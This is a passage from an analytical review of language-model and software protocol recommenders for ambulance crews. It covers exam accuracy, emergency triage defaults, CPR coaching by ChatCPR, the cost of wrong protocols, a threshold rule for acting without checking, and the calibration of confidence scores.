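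The team then tested two ways to improve accuracy. The first, "expert-guided" prompting, gives the model the question's subject area and certification level and asks it to use them in its reasoning. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this added at most about 2 percentage points for the large models, and 4 to 5 for a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The second was retrieval from the library and from about four million US patient records. The table shows the small model's accuracy.

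| Help given to the small model | Free questions | Subscription questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Patient records | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Reference library | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Records and library | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Both, plus expert guidance from predicted labels | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Both, plus expert guidance from correct labels | 82.2% | 80.5% |

Reference text helped much more than records of past patients, which on their own added almost nothing. The paper's headline gain of 4.59 points is the difference between the last row and the fourth, averaged over the two test sets. That gain depends on people labelling each question in advance. When a trained classifier supplied the labels, as it would have to in practice, the best average gain was 3.44 points.

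Even with every form of help, the small model still got almost one question in five wrong. The team examined 50 of its 661 errors on the free questions. In 42% of the classifications, the model used relevant text but reasoned badly. In another 20%, it had relevant text but relied on something else. The search had found nothing relevant in a further 20%, so better searching would fix only a minority of these errors. These percentages fit 59 classifications rather than 50, so some errors apparently had more than one cause. Most of the rest were misread questions. For example, when asked for the age cut-off for using a defibrillator on a patient, the model chose 18 instead of 1, as if the question were about the person operating it.

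Larger models passed the exam comfortably. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed a commercial simulation of the certification tests at all four levels, even without retrieval or expert guidance. Adding both raised most of its scores but made it slower, increasing the time for the lowest level from 22 minutes to 75. The simulation has at most 150 questions, so the slower version took at least 30 seconds per question on average, while EMSAssist's target is five seconds.

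Passing such an exam is weak evidence that a model can choose the right protocol on scene. The exam lists the correct answer among about four options, so guessing alone scores roughly 25%. The free test questions average 19 tokens, about one sentence, and their writers have already picked out the facts that matter. An exam might describe a confused, sweating man with a glucose of 38 and ask for the treatment, but a crew that finds him at his desk must first decide to measure his glucose, despite a dispatch note reading "possible stroke" and a distracting bottle of tablets. Exam answers also follow national teaching rather than an agency's own rules, and a mistake about anatomy lowers the score as much as a mistake about a child's airway. The models did best on anatomy and drugs and worse on trauma, airways and children, where questions more often require several steps of reasoning.

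### Deciding who needs emergency care

A model can also judge a patient's condition well and then recommend the wrong action. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examined this using cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. In that test, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department, and about 10% of the patients who did not need to go. It advised some patients with life-threatening complications of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

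Yamin and colleagues asked several models for the probability that the patient in each case needed emergency care and, in a separate session, for a recommendation. They used the two sets of answers to work out how heavily each model in effect weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral.

The models in the main comparison ranked the patients in nearly the right order, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Their recommendations varied much more. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which also ranked the cases well.

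The researchers then added a sentence to the request saying how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral. If it is ten times as serious, the model should refer anyone whose probability of having an emergency is above 1 in 11. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the danger in the default behaviour therefore seems to have come from how the model weighed the two errors when the request didn't specify their relative seriousness.

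That remedy has limits. Small models without extra reasoning time barely changed their answers when the prompt stated how serious each kind of error was, and the Claude models changed theirs in the right direction, but not enough. ChatGPT Health also missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would predict, so how it weighs errors does not explain the whole failure. Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the version in the earlier study is no longer available.

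The main analysis also includes few emergencies, only 64 of its 576 cases. The cases come in sets of 16 that vary details such as the patient's race and sex, so if every set is complete, the 64 emergencies come from just four scenarios. In a broader analysis of 1,248 cases that counted borderline patients as emergencies, the models ranked a random pair correctly 88% to 94% of the time, which is still good but less accurate than in the main analysis.

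None of these patients was with an ambulance crew, and sending someone to hospital is a yes-or-no decision, whereas a protocol recommender chooses among dozens of options. The finding about defaults probably still applies, though. The models' implicit priorities varied with the model and its reasoning setting, so a vendor that upgrades the model behind an EMS tool could make its suggestions more or less cautious even if the protocols stay the same. An agency would have to repeat its tests after each upgrade to detect such a change.

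### Giving CPR instructions

Once someone has recognised a cardiac arrest, the protocol is settled and the remaining task is to give correct, complete instructions. Early chatbots did this badly. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* reviews a study in which Birkun and Gautam found incorrect first-aid advice for heart attacks in 5 of 20 Bing answers for the United States and 9 of 20 for India. In another study it reviews, a bystander was unsure whether the victim was breathing, and the chatbot failed to ask for the address in 5 of 10 attempts.

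Desai, Majhail and colleagues reported a test of newer models in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, they had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral coach a bystander through simulated cardiac arrests in patients from toddlers to the elderly. They scored the instructions against a checklist of basic steps, such as where to press on the chest and how fast, and more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. They then built ChatCPR, a CPR-coaching system that draws on dispatchers' training materials, and compared it with human dispatchers on 12 archived emergency calls.

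| Who gave the instructions | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, simulated arrests | 90% (range 79–97%) | 70% (range 61–75%) |
| ChatCPR, simulated arrests | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, 12 archived calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, 12 archived calls | 100% | 99% |

The general models' results are the clearest evidence that a language model can have the right protocol and still omit parts of it. Grok and Claude did best on the basic steps, missing 3% of them, and no model gave more than 75% of the advanced steps.

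ChatCPR's perfect score in the simulations is weak evidence, because its developers had revised it to fix failures seen in the same scenarios. The archived calls are a fairer test, since they were new to the system. John Ayers, who co-wrote the study, reports in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that the comparison was blind. The system fell short on one item in one call, when it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order. The dispatchers did worst relative to the system on items such as telling the caller to fetch a defibrillator and to let the chest recoil.

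ChatCPR met every basic item on all 12 calls, but so small a sample cannot rule out an occasional serious failure. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of calls on which it would meet every basic item extends down to 76%. A dispatcher had given CPR instructions in each call, so somebody had already recognised the arrest. Recognition is a large part of the difficulty. Ayers says dispatchers take about 75 seconds on average to recognise an arrest, and compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. Because the sample included only recognised arrests, it cannot show how often ChatCPR would miss one, or tell a caller to start CPR on someone who had only fainted.

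The comparison also measured only the instructions, not how callers responded to them. The callers on the recordings were answering a dispatcher, so nobody knows whether they would have understood ChatCPR, obeyed it or started compressions sooner. A dispatcher who skips an item may be right to hurry a panicking caller. The team that built the system also designed the test. In the interview *ChatCPR*, Desai, Ayers and Horvat (2026) call for trials with real callers to find out whether the system speeds up compressions or saves lives.

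### The dispute over chatbots in ambulances

In an essay for Handtevy, Antevy argues that a chatbot should not guide time-critical care and that crews should always see the protocol text their medical director approved. A paramedic who follows the signed protocol acts within the limits of their licence, he writes, and in 21 states the state's own medical director signs it. No physician has approved a chatbot's paraphrase, so if a patient is harmed, it is unclear who is responsible for the wording. He adds that retrieval reduces but does not eliminate invented content, that the order of steps in a protocol is part of its clinical meaning, and that reading a paragraph takes more attention than opening the right page in two taps.

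Antevy's company sells tools of the kind he recommends, but the test results support much of his case. Even with retrieval, the small Virginia model answered almost a fifth of the questions wrong, often when the right text was available. General models left out CPR steps that a printed card would have included. Antevy also cites a mathematical proof that language models can never be free of invented content. The proof is of limited use to an agency because it doesn't show whether errors affect one answer in ten or one in ten thousand.

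Other parts of his argument have less support. He writes that if a chatbot is asked for "the ketamine dose" and has to pick one, it will be wrong about as often as right, but he gives no test of this. A carefully built system can mostly keep steps in order, since ChatCPR's only lapse in the 12 calls was one misplaced question. None of these tests measured how much of a crew's attention a chatbot takes up. Approved text also helps only if people use it, and dispatchers gave only 63% of the advanced steps on those calls even though they have protocols.

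ChatCPR's developers, Desai, Ayers and Horvat, base their case on consistency. Software does not tire or forget steps, they argue, and it gives the same instructions at any hour. They agree with Antevy that general chatbots are not good enough, and think developers should build clinical expertise into the system. Their argument is strongest for an untrained bystander who would otherwise wait for instructions. A paramedic has both training and a protocol, so a chatbot can help less and has more chances to make a mistake. UC San Diego's account proposes the system as a training aid for first responders. The Virginia team is similarly cautious, saying its own models must never be the sole basis for a treatment decision.

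Antevy exempts software that finds the approved protocol and displays it with its source, so the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. A language model in such a tool could turn the crew's speech into standard symptom terms, as in TeleEMS, or help rank the protocols. The screen would then show the signed page unaltered, not a model's paraphrase. This would use the models for recognition, where they have tested well.

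Showing the crew the approved protocol page does not correct a wrong choice of protocol. If the software ranks stroke first for the man at his desk, the crew gets the approved page for a condition he may not have. The page still has one advantage over a chatbot's summary. Stroke protocols commonly tell the crew to check blood glucose, which is the step most likely to reveal the mistake, and a summary could leave it out.

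## What a wrong protocol costs, and how sure one must be to act

Crews also choose wrong protocols without software, so a recommender is worth following only if it does better than a crew working without it. That comparison should consider how harmful the mistakes are as well as how many there are. Alerting a hospital's stroke team needlessly does little harm, but pushing a needle into a healthy chest can kill the patient.

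### How often crews misjudge a condition

Researchers usually compare the crew's working diagnosis with the one the hospital records later. *Diagnostic agreement between emergency medical service and emergency department physicians* (Veldhuis, Gouma and colleagues, 2024) covers 735 adults who arrived by ambulance at two Amsterdam hospitals in 2021. The nurses who staff Dutch ambulances agreed with the emergency department in 79.5% of cases. *The accuracy of preliminary diagnoses made by paramedics* (Koivulahti, Tommila and Haavisto, 2020) reports 70% agreement in 378 cases from one Finnish hospital district, where 87% of the calls were low priority.

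Physicians in the field don't necessarily score higher. In *Diagnostic Agreement between Prehospital Emergency and In-Hospital Physicians*, Ramadanov, Klein and colleagues (2019) found that emergency physicians in one German service agreed with hospital physicians 64.1% of the time. Veldhuis and colleagues suggest that finer categories explain the gap. The German physicians had to name low blood sugar itself, for example, while the Dutch nurses only had to pick the right broad group, such as endocrine and metabolic emergencies. Choosing among 43 protocols is probably closer to the German task.

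Crews diagnose most accurately when they can see an injury or read an instrument. The Dutch nurses were right in 94% of the cases they judged to be injuries, but in only 48% of those they judged to be endocrine or metabolic (just 23 patients). Low blood sugar is a metabolic problem, but the German physicians got it right 97% of the time, presumably because a meter measures it directly. The Finnish paramedics recognised 93% of abnormal heart rhythms, which show on an electrocardiogram, and 54% of pneumonias, which usually need an X-ray to confirm.

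The paramedics scored lowest on infections, at 31%. When a patient had influenza or a urinary infection, they typically wrote "fever" or "general weakness", which Koivulahti and colleagues consider reasonable. The patient would probably have received the same ambulance care either way, so an error rate of 30% overstates how often a misjudgement changed a patient's care.

The opposite problem occurs with stroke, where a good average hides serious misses. *Accuracy of Emergency Medical Services Dispatcher and Crew Diagnosis of Stroke* covers 709 patients in Philadelphia between 2009 and 2012, of whom 400 had had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage whose symptoms pass. Crews recognised 57.5% of the 400, and 69.1% of their stroke diagnoses were right. They did better with the patients who had most to gain from fast treatment, recognising 80.2% of strokes that were at least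 moderately severe and less than six hours old. The Dutch figure for neurological emergencies is higher, at 90%, but Veldhuis and colleagues grouped patients by the nurse's diagnosis. A stroke that a nurse took for an infection would therefore lower the figure for infections and not the one for neurological emergencies.

A recommender's top-1 accuracy measures how often it agrees with crews, not with the hospital, so it is not comparable with these rates. Suppose crews choose correctly on 80% of calls and software agrees with them on 76.5%, the rate in the Virginia reports. The software is then right on only 56.5% of calls if it repeats every crew mistake, and on 96.5% if it corrects every one. The published tests do not narrow that range, so nobody knows whether a recommender chooses correctly more often than an unaided crew.

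### Wrong doses, even with the right protocol

A crew with the right protocol can still give the wrong amount of a drug, and with children it often does. Siebert, Bloudeau and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors*, ran a randomised trial in which 150 Swiss paramedics treated a simulated cardiac arrest in an 18-month-old. A physician ordered four drugs in turn, and the researchers repeated the child's weight each time, so the paramedics did not have to choose a protocol or estimate the weight. The 76 paramedics who used their usual methods still got 62.8% of 304 preparations wrong, and each made at least one error. Those who used an app that guides the preparation got 5.7% wrong. Most of the errors were doses more than 10% off, and the rest were failures to calculate a dose without help or to dilute a drug properly.

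Dosing errors are also common on real calls. *Medication dosing errors in pediatric patients treated by emergency medical services* (2012) examined 360 doses that Michigan paramedics gave to children between 2004 and 2006. Of these, 34.7% were off by at least 20%, as were 60.9% of the epinephrine (adrenaline) doses. When paramedics gave too much of the concentrated form into a vein or bone, the mean error was 808%. Drawing up the concentrated form in the volume meant for the form ten times weaker would produce a similar error, though the records don't establish the cause.

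The largest study covers 990,497 encounters with children at about 2,000 US agencies. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2023), only 42.6% of doses of ten common drugs matched national guidelines, and most of the rest were too small. These figures probably overstate the crews' mistakes, because some local protocols set different doses from the national ones, and a paramedic who followed the agency's protocol could count as deviating.

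Dosing aids reduce these errors by very different amounts. In *Rappaport Study 2022*, crews with a guide that lists precalculated volumes by age gave correct doses 89.4% of the time. Handtevy (2026), promoting a study of its own platform, reports 97% in a group of agencies in upstate New York. But in *Assessing the Influence of a Statewide Dosing Reference Aid*, Harmer, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) watched 11 Michigan crews treat simulated children with the state's dosing guide at hand, and 19 of 66 doses were wrong. Six crew errors came from a large volume of air in the syringe, and six from diluting a drug improperly while following the guide. Crews are unlikely to record air they didn't notice, so accuracy figures based on their care reports may be too high.

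For a sick child, then, help with the dose might prevent more harm than a better choice of protocol, so a protocol recommender cannot be judged only by whether it selects the right protocol.

### Wrong treatment, missing treatment and delay

A wrong protocol can lead a crew to give a harmful treatment, leave out one the patient needs, or start the right treatment late.

In needle decompression, a paramedic pushes a needle through the chest wall to release air that is squeezing the lung and heart, a condition called tension pneumothorax. The needle can puncture a healthy lung or a blood vessel. Roche, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Prehospital Ultrasound Training on Simulated Paramedic Clinical Decision-Making*, cite a finding that 22% of patients who had the procedure before reaching hospital had no pneumothorax. But it can also save a patient who would otherwise die within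 minutes, so crews cannot avoid the risk by never using it.

Giving too little treatment is less visible, but it accounts for most of the dosing errors. In the usual-methods group of the Swiss trial, 130 of the 172 doses that were more than 10% off were too small. Relias Media's *Was Child Brought to ED by EMS?* reports the same tendency in the US records for seizure and sedating drugs. Sriram Ramgopal, who co-wrote that study, explains in *EMS Crews May Not Always Follow Guidelines When Dosing Kids* (Collins, 2023) that too little of the drug does not stop the seizure, and that the risk of complications rises the longer the seizure lasts.

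A wrong protocol can delay care. *Telephone triage and dispatch of ambulances* found that stroke patients took 11 minutes longer to reach hospital when the emergency call centre failed to identify their stroke. They were delayed because the call centre sent help less urgently.

The man at his desk could be harmed mainly by the treatment he doesn't get. If his blood sugar is very low and the crew follows a stroke protocol without measuring it, nothing they give him is likely to hurt him, but his brain is short of glucose for the whole journey. If the crew notices the mistake after two minutes, the harm is small. So the harm from a wrong protocol depends on both what it contains and how soon someone notices the mistake.

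Many protocols also start with the same steps: securing the airway, supporting breathing, taking vital signs and, for a confused patient, measuring glucose. Choosing the wrong one of two such protocols makes no difference until the crew reaches the first step that only one of them contains. Until then, the crew can check the suggestion while working, with almost no delay.

It is hard to establish how much misjudged conditions harm patients overall. Among the Amsterdam patients, 8.5% of those the nurses had misjudged died within 28 days, compared with 6.6% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few deaths, the data fit a death rate among misjudged patients anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to about 7 points higher than among the others. Fewer of the misjudged patients needed intensive care (4.6% against 7.9%), though that difference could also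 be chance. These results are compatible with most errors being harmless and a few being fatal.

### When to act without checking

These harms give a rule for deciding whether to follow a suggestion at once. Let *p* be the probability that the suggestion is right for this patient, *C* the harm of following it if it is wrong, and *d* the harm of the delay needed to check it. Assume for now that the check always reveals the truth.

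If the crew follows the suggestion at once, it does harm only when the suggestion is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the crew checks first, it always ends up with the right protocol but pays for the delay, so the expected harm is *d*. Acting at once is better when

(1 − p)C < d,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − d/C.

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to measure either one in absolute terms.

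| Harm of a wrong protocol, as a multiple of the harm of delay (C/d) | Probability needed to act at once |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | any |
| 2 | above 0.50 |
| 4.3 | above 0.77 |
| 10 | above 0.90 |
| 50 | above 0.98 |

With *p* at 0.765, the top-1 accuracy on the Virginia reports, acting without checking makes sense only if *C* is less than about 4.3 times *d*. With *p* at 0.60, the accuracy measured on ten spoken narratives, *C* must be less than 2.5 times *d*. A suggestion of average reliability is therefore good enough to act on only when a mistake would do little harm or waiting is dangerous.

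The first example is an error that does little harm. The man's glucose is normal, the software suggests the stroke protocol, and the crew is deciding whether to alert the hospital's stroke team now or phone a physician first. The invented harm values are 3 for a needless alert, which takes specialists away from other work, and 2 for waiting for the physician, since the man may be losing brain tissue. The threshold is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. At a *p* of 0.765, alerting at once has an expected harm of 0.235 × 3 = 0.7, compared with 2 for waiting, so the crew should alert the team now.

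A crew needs to be surer of a suggestion when a wrong one could do serious harm. Suppose a driver is short of breath after a crash, and the software suggests needle decompression. The crew carries an ultrasound device that can show whether air is trapped, and Roche and colleagues cite a mean time of 2.6 minutes for such a scan. If an unnecessary decompression has a harm of 40 and the delay a harm of 4, the threshold for acting at once rises to 0.90. With *p* still at 0.765, acting at once has an expected harm of 9.4, more than twice that of scanning first.

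If the driver's blood pressure then collapses, the same 2.6-minute delay might kill him. Raising *d* to 20 lowers the threshold to 0.50, so the crew should use the needle without waiting for the scan. Because the threshold can change even when the software's reliability and the danger of the needle stay the same, an agency can't set one confidence level above which crews should always follow the software.

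The formula counts the delay as a harm to every patient, including those for whom the suggestion was wrong. If waiting harms only patients with a correct suggestion, the expected harm of checking is *pd* and the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *d*). The threshold then rises only from 0.90 to 0.91 for the needle, but from 0.33 to 0.60 for the stroke alert. A *p* of 0.765 is still above the threshold for the stroke alert and below it for the needle.

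A quick check affects the decision more than a small gain in accuracy does. As *d* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, so a crew should nearly always make a check that takes seconds, such as measuring the man's glucose or taking an electrocardiogram. Roche and colleagues cite evidence that electrocardiograms raised the share of suspected heart attacks that were real from 33% to 93%.

Looking up a written protocol used to be much slower. In *Exclusion of context knowledge in the development of prehospital guidelines*, Andersson Hagiwara, Suserud and colleagues (2013) accompanied Swedish crews on 30 missions and found that they seldom consulted the guidelines while assessing a patient. The main volume had 194 large pages and no index. One nurse said that when a patient is extremely ill, "it takes too much time". An app that opens the right page in two taps lowers *d*, so it is worth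 checking some suggestions that a crew with a paper binder would have had to accept or reject without checking.

### Checks that fail

Assuming that a check reveals the truth is optimistic. Responders usually check by phoning a physician, but *Comparing the diagnostic concordance of tele-EMS and on-site-EMS physicians* reports that remote physicians correctly diagnosed 76.5% of 584 patients, compared with 82.0% of 634 for physicians at the scene. Remote physicians were notably worse at recognising epileptic seizures, perhaps because they could not examine the patient.

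A later trial analysis, *Comparison of the diagnostic concordance of tele-EMS and EMS physicians*, also found that on-site physicians matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis more often than tele-EMS physicians did. The real gap may be smaller, because on-site physicians more often recorded two diagnoses, which gave them a second chance to match, as a top-3 list has over a top-1 suggestion. Either way, a physician's opinion over the phone is further evidence about the patient, but it is not conclusive.

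The rule can take this into account. Let *s* be the share of wrong suggestions that the check catches, *f* the share of right suggestions that it wrongly overturns, and *M* the harm of overturning a right one. Checking then has an expected harm of

d + (1 − s)(1 − p)C + f p M.

The ultrasound experiment by Roche and colleagues gives a rough idea of *s* and *f*. They gave 31 paramedics ten written cases with 14 questions, such as whether to use the needle, before a 13-hour course and again afterwards with an ultrasound clip for each case. Correct answers rose from 55.1% to 90.6%, a net gain of about 154 out of 434 answers. Since 168 answers changed from wrong to right, this implies that about 14 changed from right to wrong. The paramedics corrected about 86% of their wrong answers and changed about 6% of their right answers to wrong ones.

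In the needle example, suppose withholding the needle from a patient who needs it is as harmful as using it on one who does not, so *M* is also 40. Scanning first then has an expected harm of 4 + 1.3 + 1.8, or 7.1, instead of 4. This is still lower than the 9.4 for acting at once, but by much less than before. The true margin could be even smaller, because the paramedics answered the same questions twice, on paper, and did not have to obtain the image from a struggling patient in a moving ambulance.

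### Harms on different scales

The rule needs *C* and *d* in the same units, and the harms it compares often fall on different people. Calling the stroke team unnecessarily hardly affects the patient, but it may delay care for somebody else. *The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study* (Miles, Jacques and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in decisions about who should go to hospital. In a survey using written cases, paramedics chose to transport 89% of the patients who needed to go and 49% of those who did not. This caution can cause harm when ambulances have to queue outside the hospital. Miles and colleagues cite a report by English ambulance chiefs in which 80% of patients who waited more than an hour in such a queue came to some harm.

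Emergency services already accept false alarms to avoid missing cases, usually without stating how many they will accept for each case found. The call centre in *Telephone triage and dispatch of ambulances* recognised 77% of strokes, but only 16% of the patients it flagged had one, or about five false alarms for each stroke found. According to *Activation of Emergency Department Stroke Protocol by Emergency Medical Services*, ambulance crews in Israel count any illness that causes neurological deficits as a possible stroke, so they activate the protocol more often than the hospital would.

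In the Philadelphia data, dispatchers had flagged 90 of the strokes that the crews missed. If the hospital had prepared whenever either the dispatcher or the crew suspected a stroke, it would have been ready for 80% of strokes instead of 57.5%. Based on the published percentages, it would also have had about 206 more false alarms, or 2.3 for each extra stroke caught. Anyone who thinks a missed stroke is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm should accept that rate, and most physicians probably would. Few would accept 200 false alarms per extra stroke, and the hard decisions are at rates between these two.

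Choosing a cut-off by statistical convention can hide the decision about how much each kind of error matters. Miles and colleagues set the cut-off for their own model, which predicts avoidable trips to hospital, at the point nearest the top-left corner of a standard accuracy plot. This gives the two error rates equal weight. The method is reasonable for describing a model's performance but would be a poor way to run a service, because sending a well patient to hospital is rarely as harmful as leaving a sick one at home.

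To use the rule, an agency only needs to know whether a mistake is roughly twice as bad as the delay or fifty times as bad. Physicians would agree on that much for many pairs of protocols. Disagreement is most likely to change the decision when the ratio is near the break-even point, but there the two choices have similar expected harm.

### The right probability for this patient

The software's average accuracy is the wrong value of *p* for most patients. Suppose it is right on 95% of chest-pain calls and 40% of metabolic emergencies. If two-thirds of calls are for chest pain and the rest are metabolic, its average is about 77%. Crews who used that figure for every call would check the software's suggestion too often on chest-pain calls and too seldom on metabolic ones.

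The crew also has information that changes *p*. Koivulahti and colleagues asked paramedics to rate their own diagnoses on a scale from 4 to 10, and each extra point multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.8, which would raise a 70% chance to about 81%. A paramedic's doubt is therefore informative, and a suggestion that conflicts with a confident, well-founded impression is less likely to be right than the average suggestion. Estimating *p* for a single patient from the software's own score is a separate problem.

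### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Two systems with the same top-1 accuracy can differ greatly in the harm they cause. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 calls. System A makes 20 minor errors with a harm of 1 each, such as confusing two protocols that call for the same early care. System B makes 15 minor errors and 5 serious ones with a harm of 40 each. If crews follow every suggestion, A causes a total harm of 20 and B causes 215. Even if B eliminated ten of its minor errors, raising its top-1 accuracy to 90%, it would still cause about ten times as much harm as A.

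The dosing trial in Switzerland is a real, milder example of errors becoming rarer but larger. Paramedics who used the app gave too much of a drug 8 times, compared with 42 times in the other group, but their median excess was 175% of the prescribed dose, compared with 63%. The app was still clearly safer overall because it prevented so many errors of every size. If it had prevented fewer errors, the larger overdoses might have cancelled the benefit.

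The harm from a wrong suggestion also depends on what the responder is allowed to do. A paramedic can immediately act on a wrong suggestion to perform needle decompression and injure the patient. An EMT who isn't allowed to perform the procedure can't cause that injury by following the suggestion, though the patient may still lose time. The same list of suggestions can therefore be safer when a less qualified responder uses it, even if that responder is less able to spot the mistake.

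To compare two products by expected harm, an agency needs to know which protocols each one confuses, how often, and in which direction. The direction matters because mistaking low blood sugar for a stroke does more harm than the reverse if nobody measures glucose. Shu and colleagues made an early attempt to account for such harms in a test with their risk-weighted score for treatments. Weerasinghe and colleagues report only averages across their 43 protocols, so a medical director could not calculate the expected harm of CognitiveEMS from its published results.

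## What a confidence score can tell the responder

A responder deciding whether to act on a suggestion without checking it needs to know the probability that it is right for this patient. The software gives each suggestion a confidence score between 0 and 1. Whether that score can serve as the probability depends on how the software computes it and whether anyone has compared past scores with how often the suggestions were right.

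### Shares of a shortlist

The behaviour-tree system that Shu and colleagues built first assigns a confidence to each finding. It multiplies the speech recogniser's confidence in the words by a score for how closely those words match a medical concept. It then measures the similarity *S* between the findings and each protocol, keeps the most similar protocols and divides each one's similarity by the total for the shortlist:

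confidence = S / (sum of S over the shortlist)

The confidences therefore add up to 1, which makes it easy to compare the protocols on the list. But the division removes all information about how well any of them fits, as these invented similarities show.

| Protocol | Similarity, poor match | Similarity, strong match | Confidence in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.12 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Low blood sugar | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
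| Overdose | 0.08 | 0.40 | 27% |

A responder may see the same 40% score for a good match as for a patient whose condition none of the system's eight protocols covers. The scores of the three listed protocols add up to 100%, so the top score can never fall below 33%, even when all three are poor matches.

Bad audio can also leave the protocols' confidence scores unchanged. If the speech recogniser is equally unsure of every word, the confidence in every finding shrinks by the same factor, which cosine similarity cancels out. The ranking changes only if the recogniser is less sure of some words than others. Shu and colleagues tested the system on written records and set the speech confidence to 1 throughout, so they did not examine this.

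To score a treatment, the system multiplies its confidence in the protocol by its confidence in each finding. The result is a correct probability only if the findings are independent of each other and of the choice of protocol. Shu and colleagues assume they are, but the system chose the protocol because of those findings. The findings can also depend on each other. Confusion and slurred speech, for example, often occur together, and responders often say both into the microphone in the same sentence.

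Suppose a protocol has a confidence of 0.27 and a treatment requires five findings, each with a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.09, which is below the system's cut-off of 0.1, so the treatment disappears from the screen. But if the findings are always right or wrong together, the score should be 0.27 × 0.8, or 0.22, and the treatment would stay. Shu and colleagues see an advantage in multiplying every confidence, because dangerous treatments usually have more preconditions and so get lower scores, but it can also hide a drug that the patient needs.

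### Separate scores

Because CognitiveEMS scores each protocol separately, all its scores can be low when nothing fits. During training, the software adjusts its scores towards 1 for the protocols in each report and towards 0 for the rest. This rewards scores that match how often the protocols are correct in the training reports, but the scores often don't match on new cases. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

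When the prototype's confidence in the protocol is low, it skips a later step that recognises treatments on video. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe no such cut-off for what the glasses display, so a responder would see "stroke" whether it scored 0.95 or 0.30.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between scores and success rates, researchers sort past suggestions into bands by score and compare the mean score in each band with the share that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of suggestions in each band:

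ECE = Σ (suggestions in band / all suggestions) × |share right − mean score|

The table works this out for 100 invented suggestions.

| Score band | Suggestions | Mean score | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.94 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
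| All | 100 | 0.785 | 72 | 0.72 | | **0.105** |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.105, so the scores differ from actual accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. The gap between the overall mean score and overall accuracy is smaller, at 6.5 points, because scores that are too low in the lowest band partly offset scores that are too high in the other bands.

The top band matters most to a crew. In the needle example, a crew should act without checking only if the probability of success is above 0.90. The actual success rate in the top band is 0.80, so the crew should check even when the score is 0.94. An agency with this table could correct for this by treating any score above 0.9 as a probability of 0.80.

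Besides having a low ECE, useful scores have to be higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones. Software that attached 0.72 to every suggestion and was right 72% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help a responder decide which suggestions to check. In the emergency-referral tests by Yamin and colleagues, by contrast, the models ranked patients well but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The researchers suggest choosing the cut-off for action from a modest sample of locally reviewed cases, which can compensate for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

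Neither Shu and colleagues nor Weerasinghe and colleagues report a calibration result, and no other protocol recommender appears to have a published one. Responders therefore have no basis for treating these systems' scores as probabilities.

### Confidence stated in words

Developers can ask a large language model how sure it is of an answer. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six models each answered 2,000 medical exam questions, then rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the six models.

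| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Each model answered only 100 questions per subject, so some of that spread may be due to chance. Even so, a model that is well calibrated on average could be overconfident about a particular kind of emergency.

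These errors are fairly small, but the right answer was among the options for every question. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right answer in 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models chose that option only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.60, and its average stated confidence was still 69%. The test is a little unfair because the questions kept all their facts and lacked only the right option. But the same problem arises when a recommender has a fixed list and a patient needs a protocol that isn't on it.

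When the same team added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, the models' confidence hardly changed. This was arguably correct, because the details themselves had not changed and accuracy stayed about the same, but the researchers count it as a failure.

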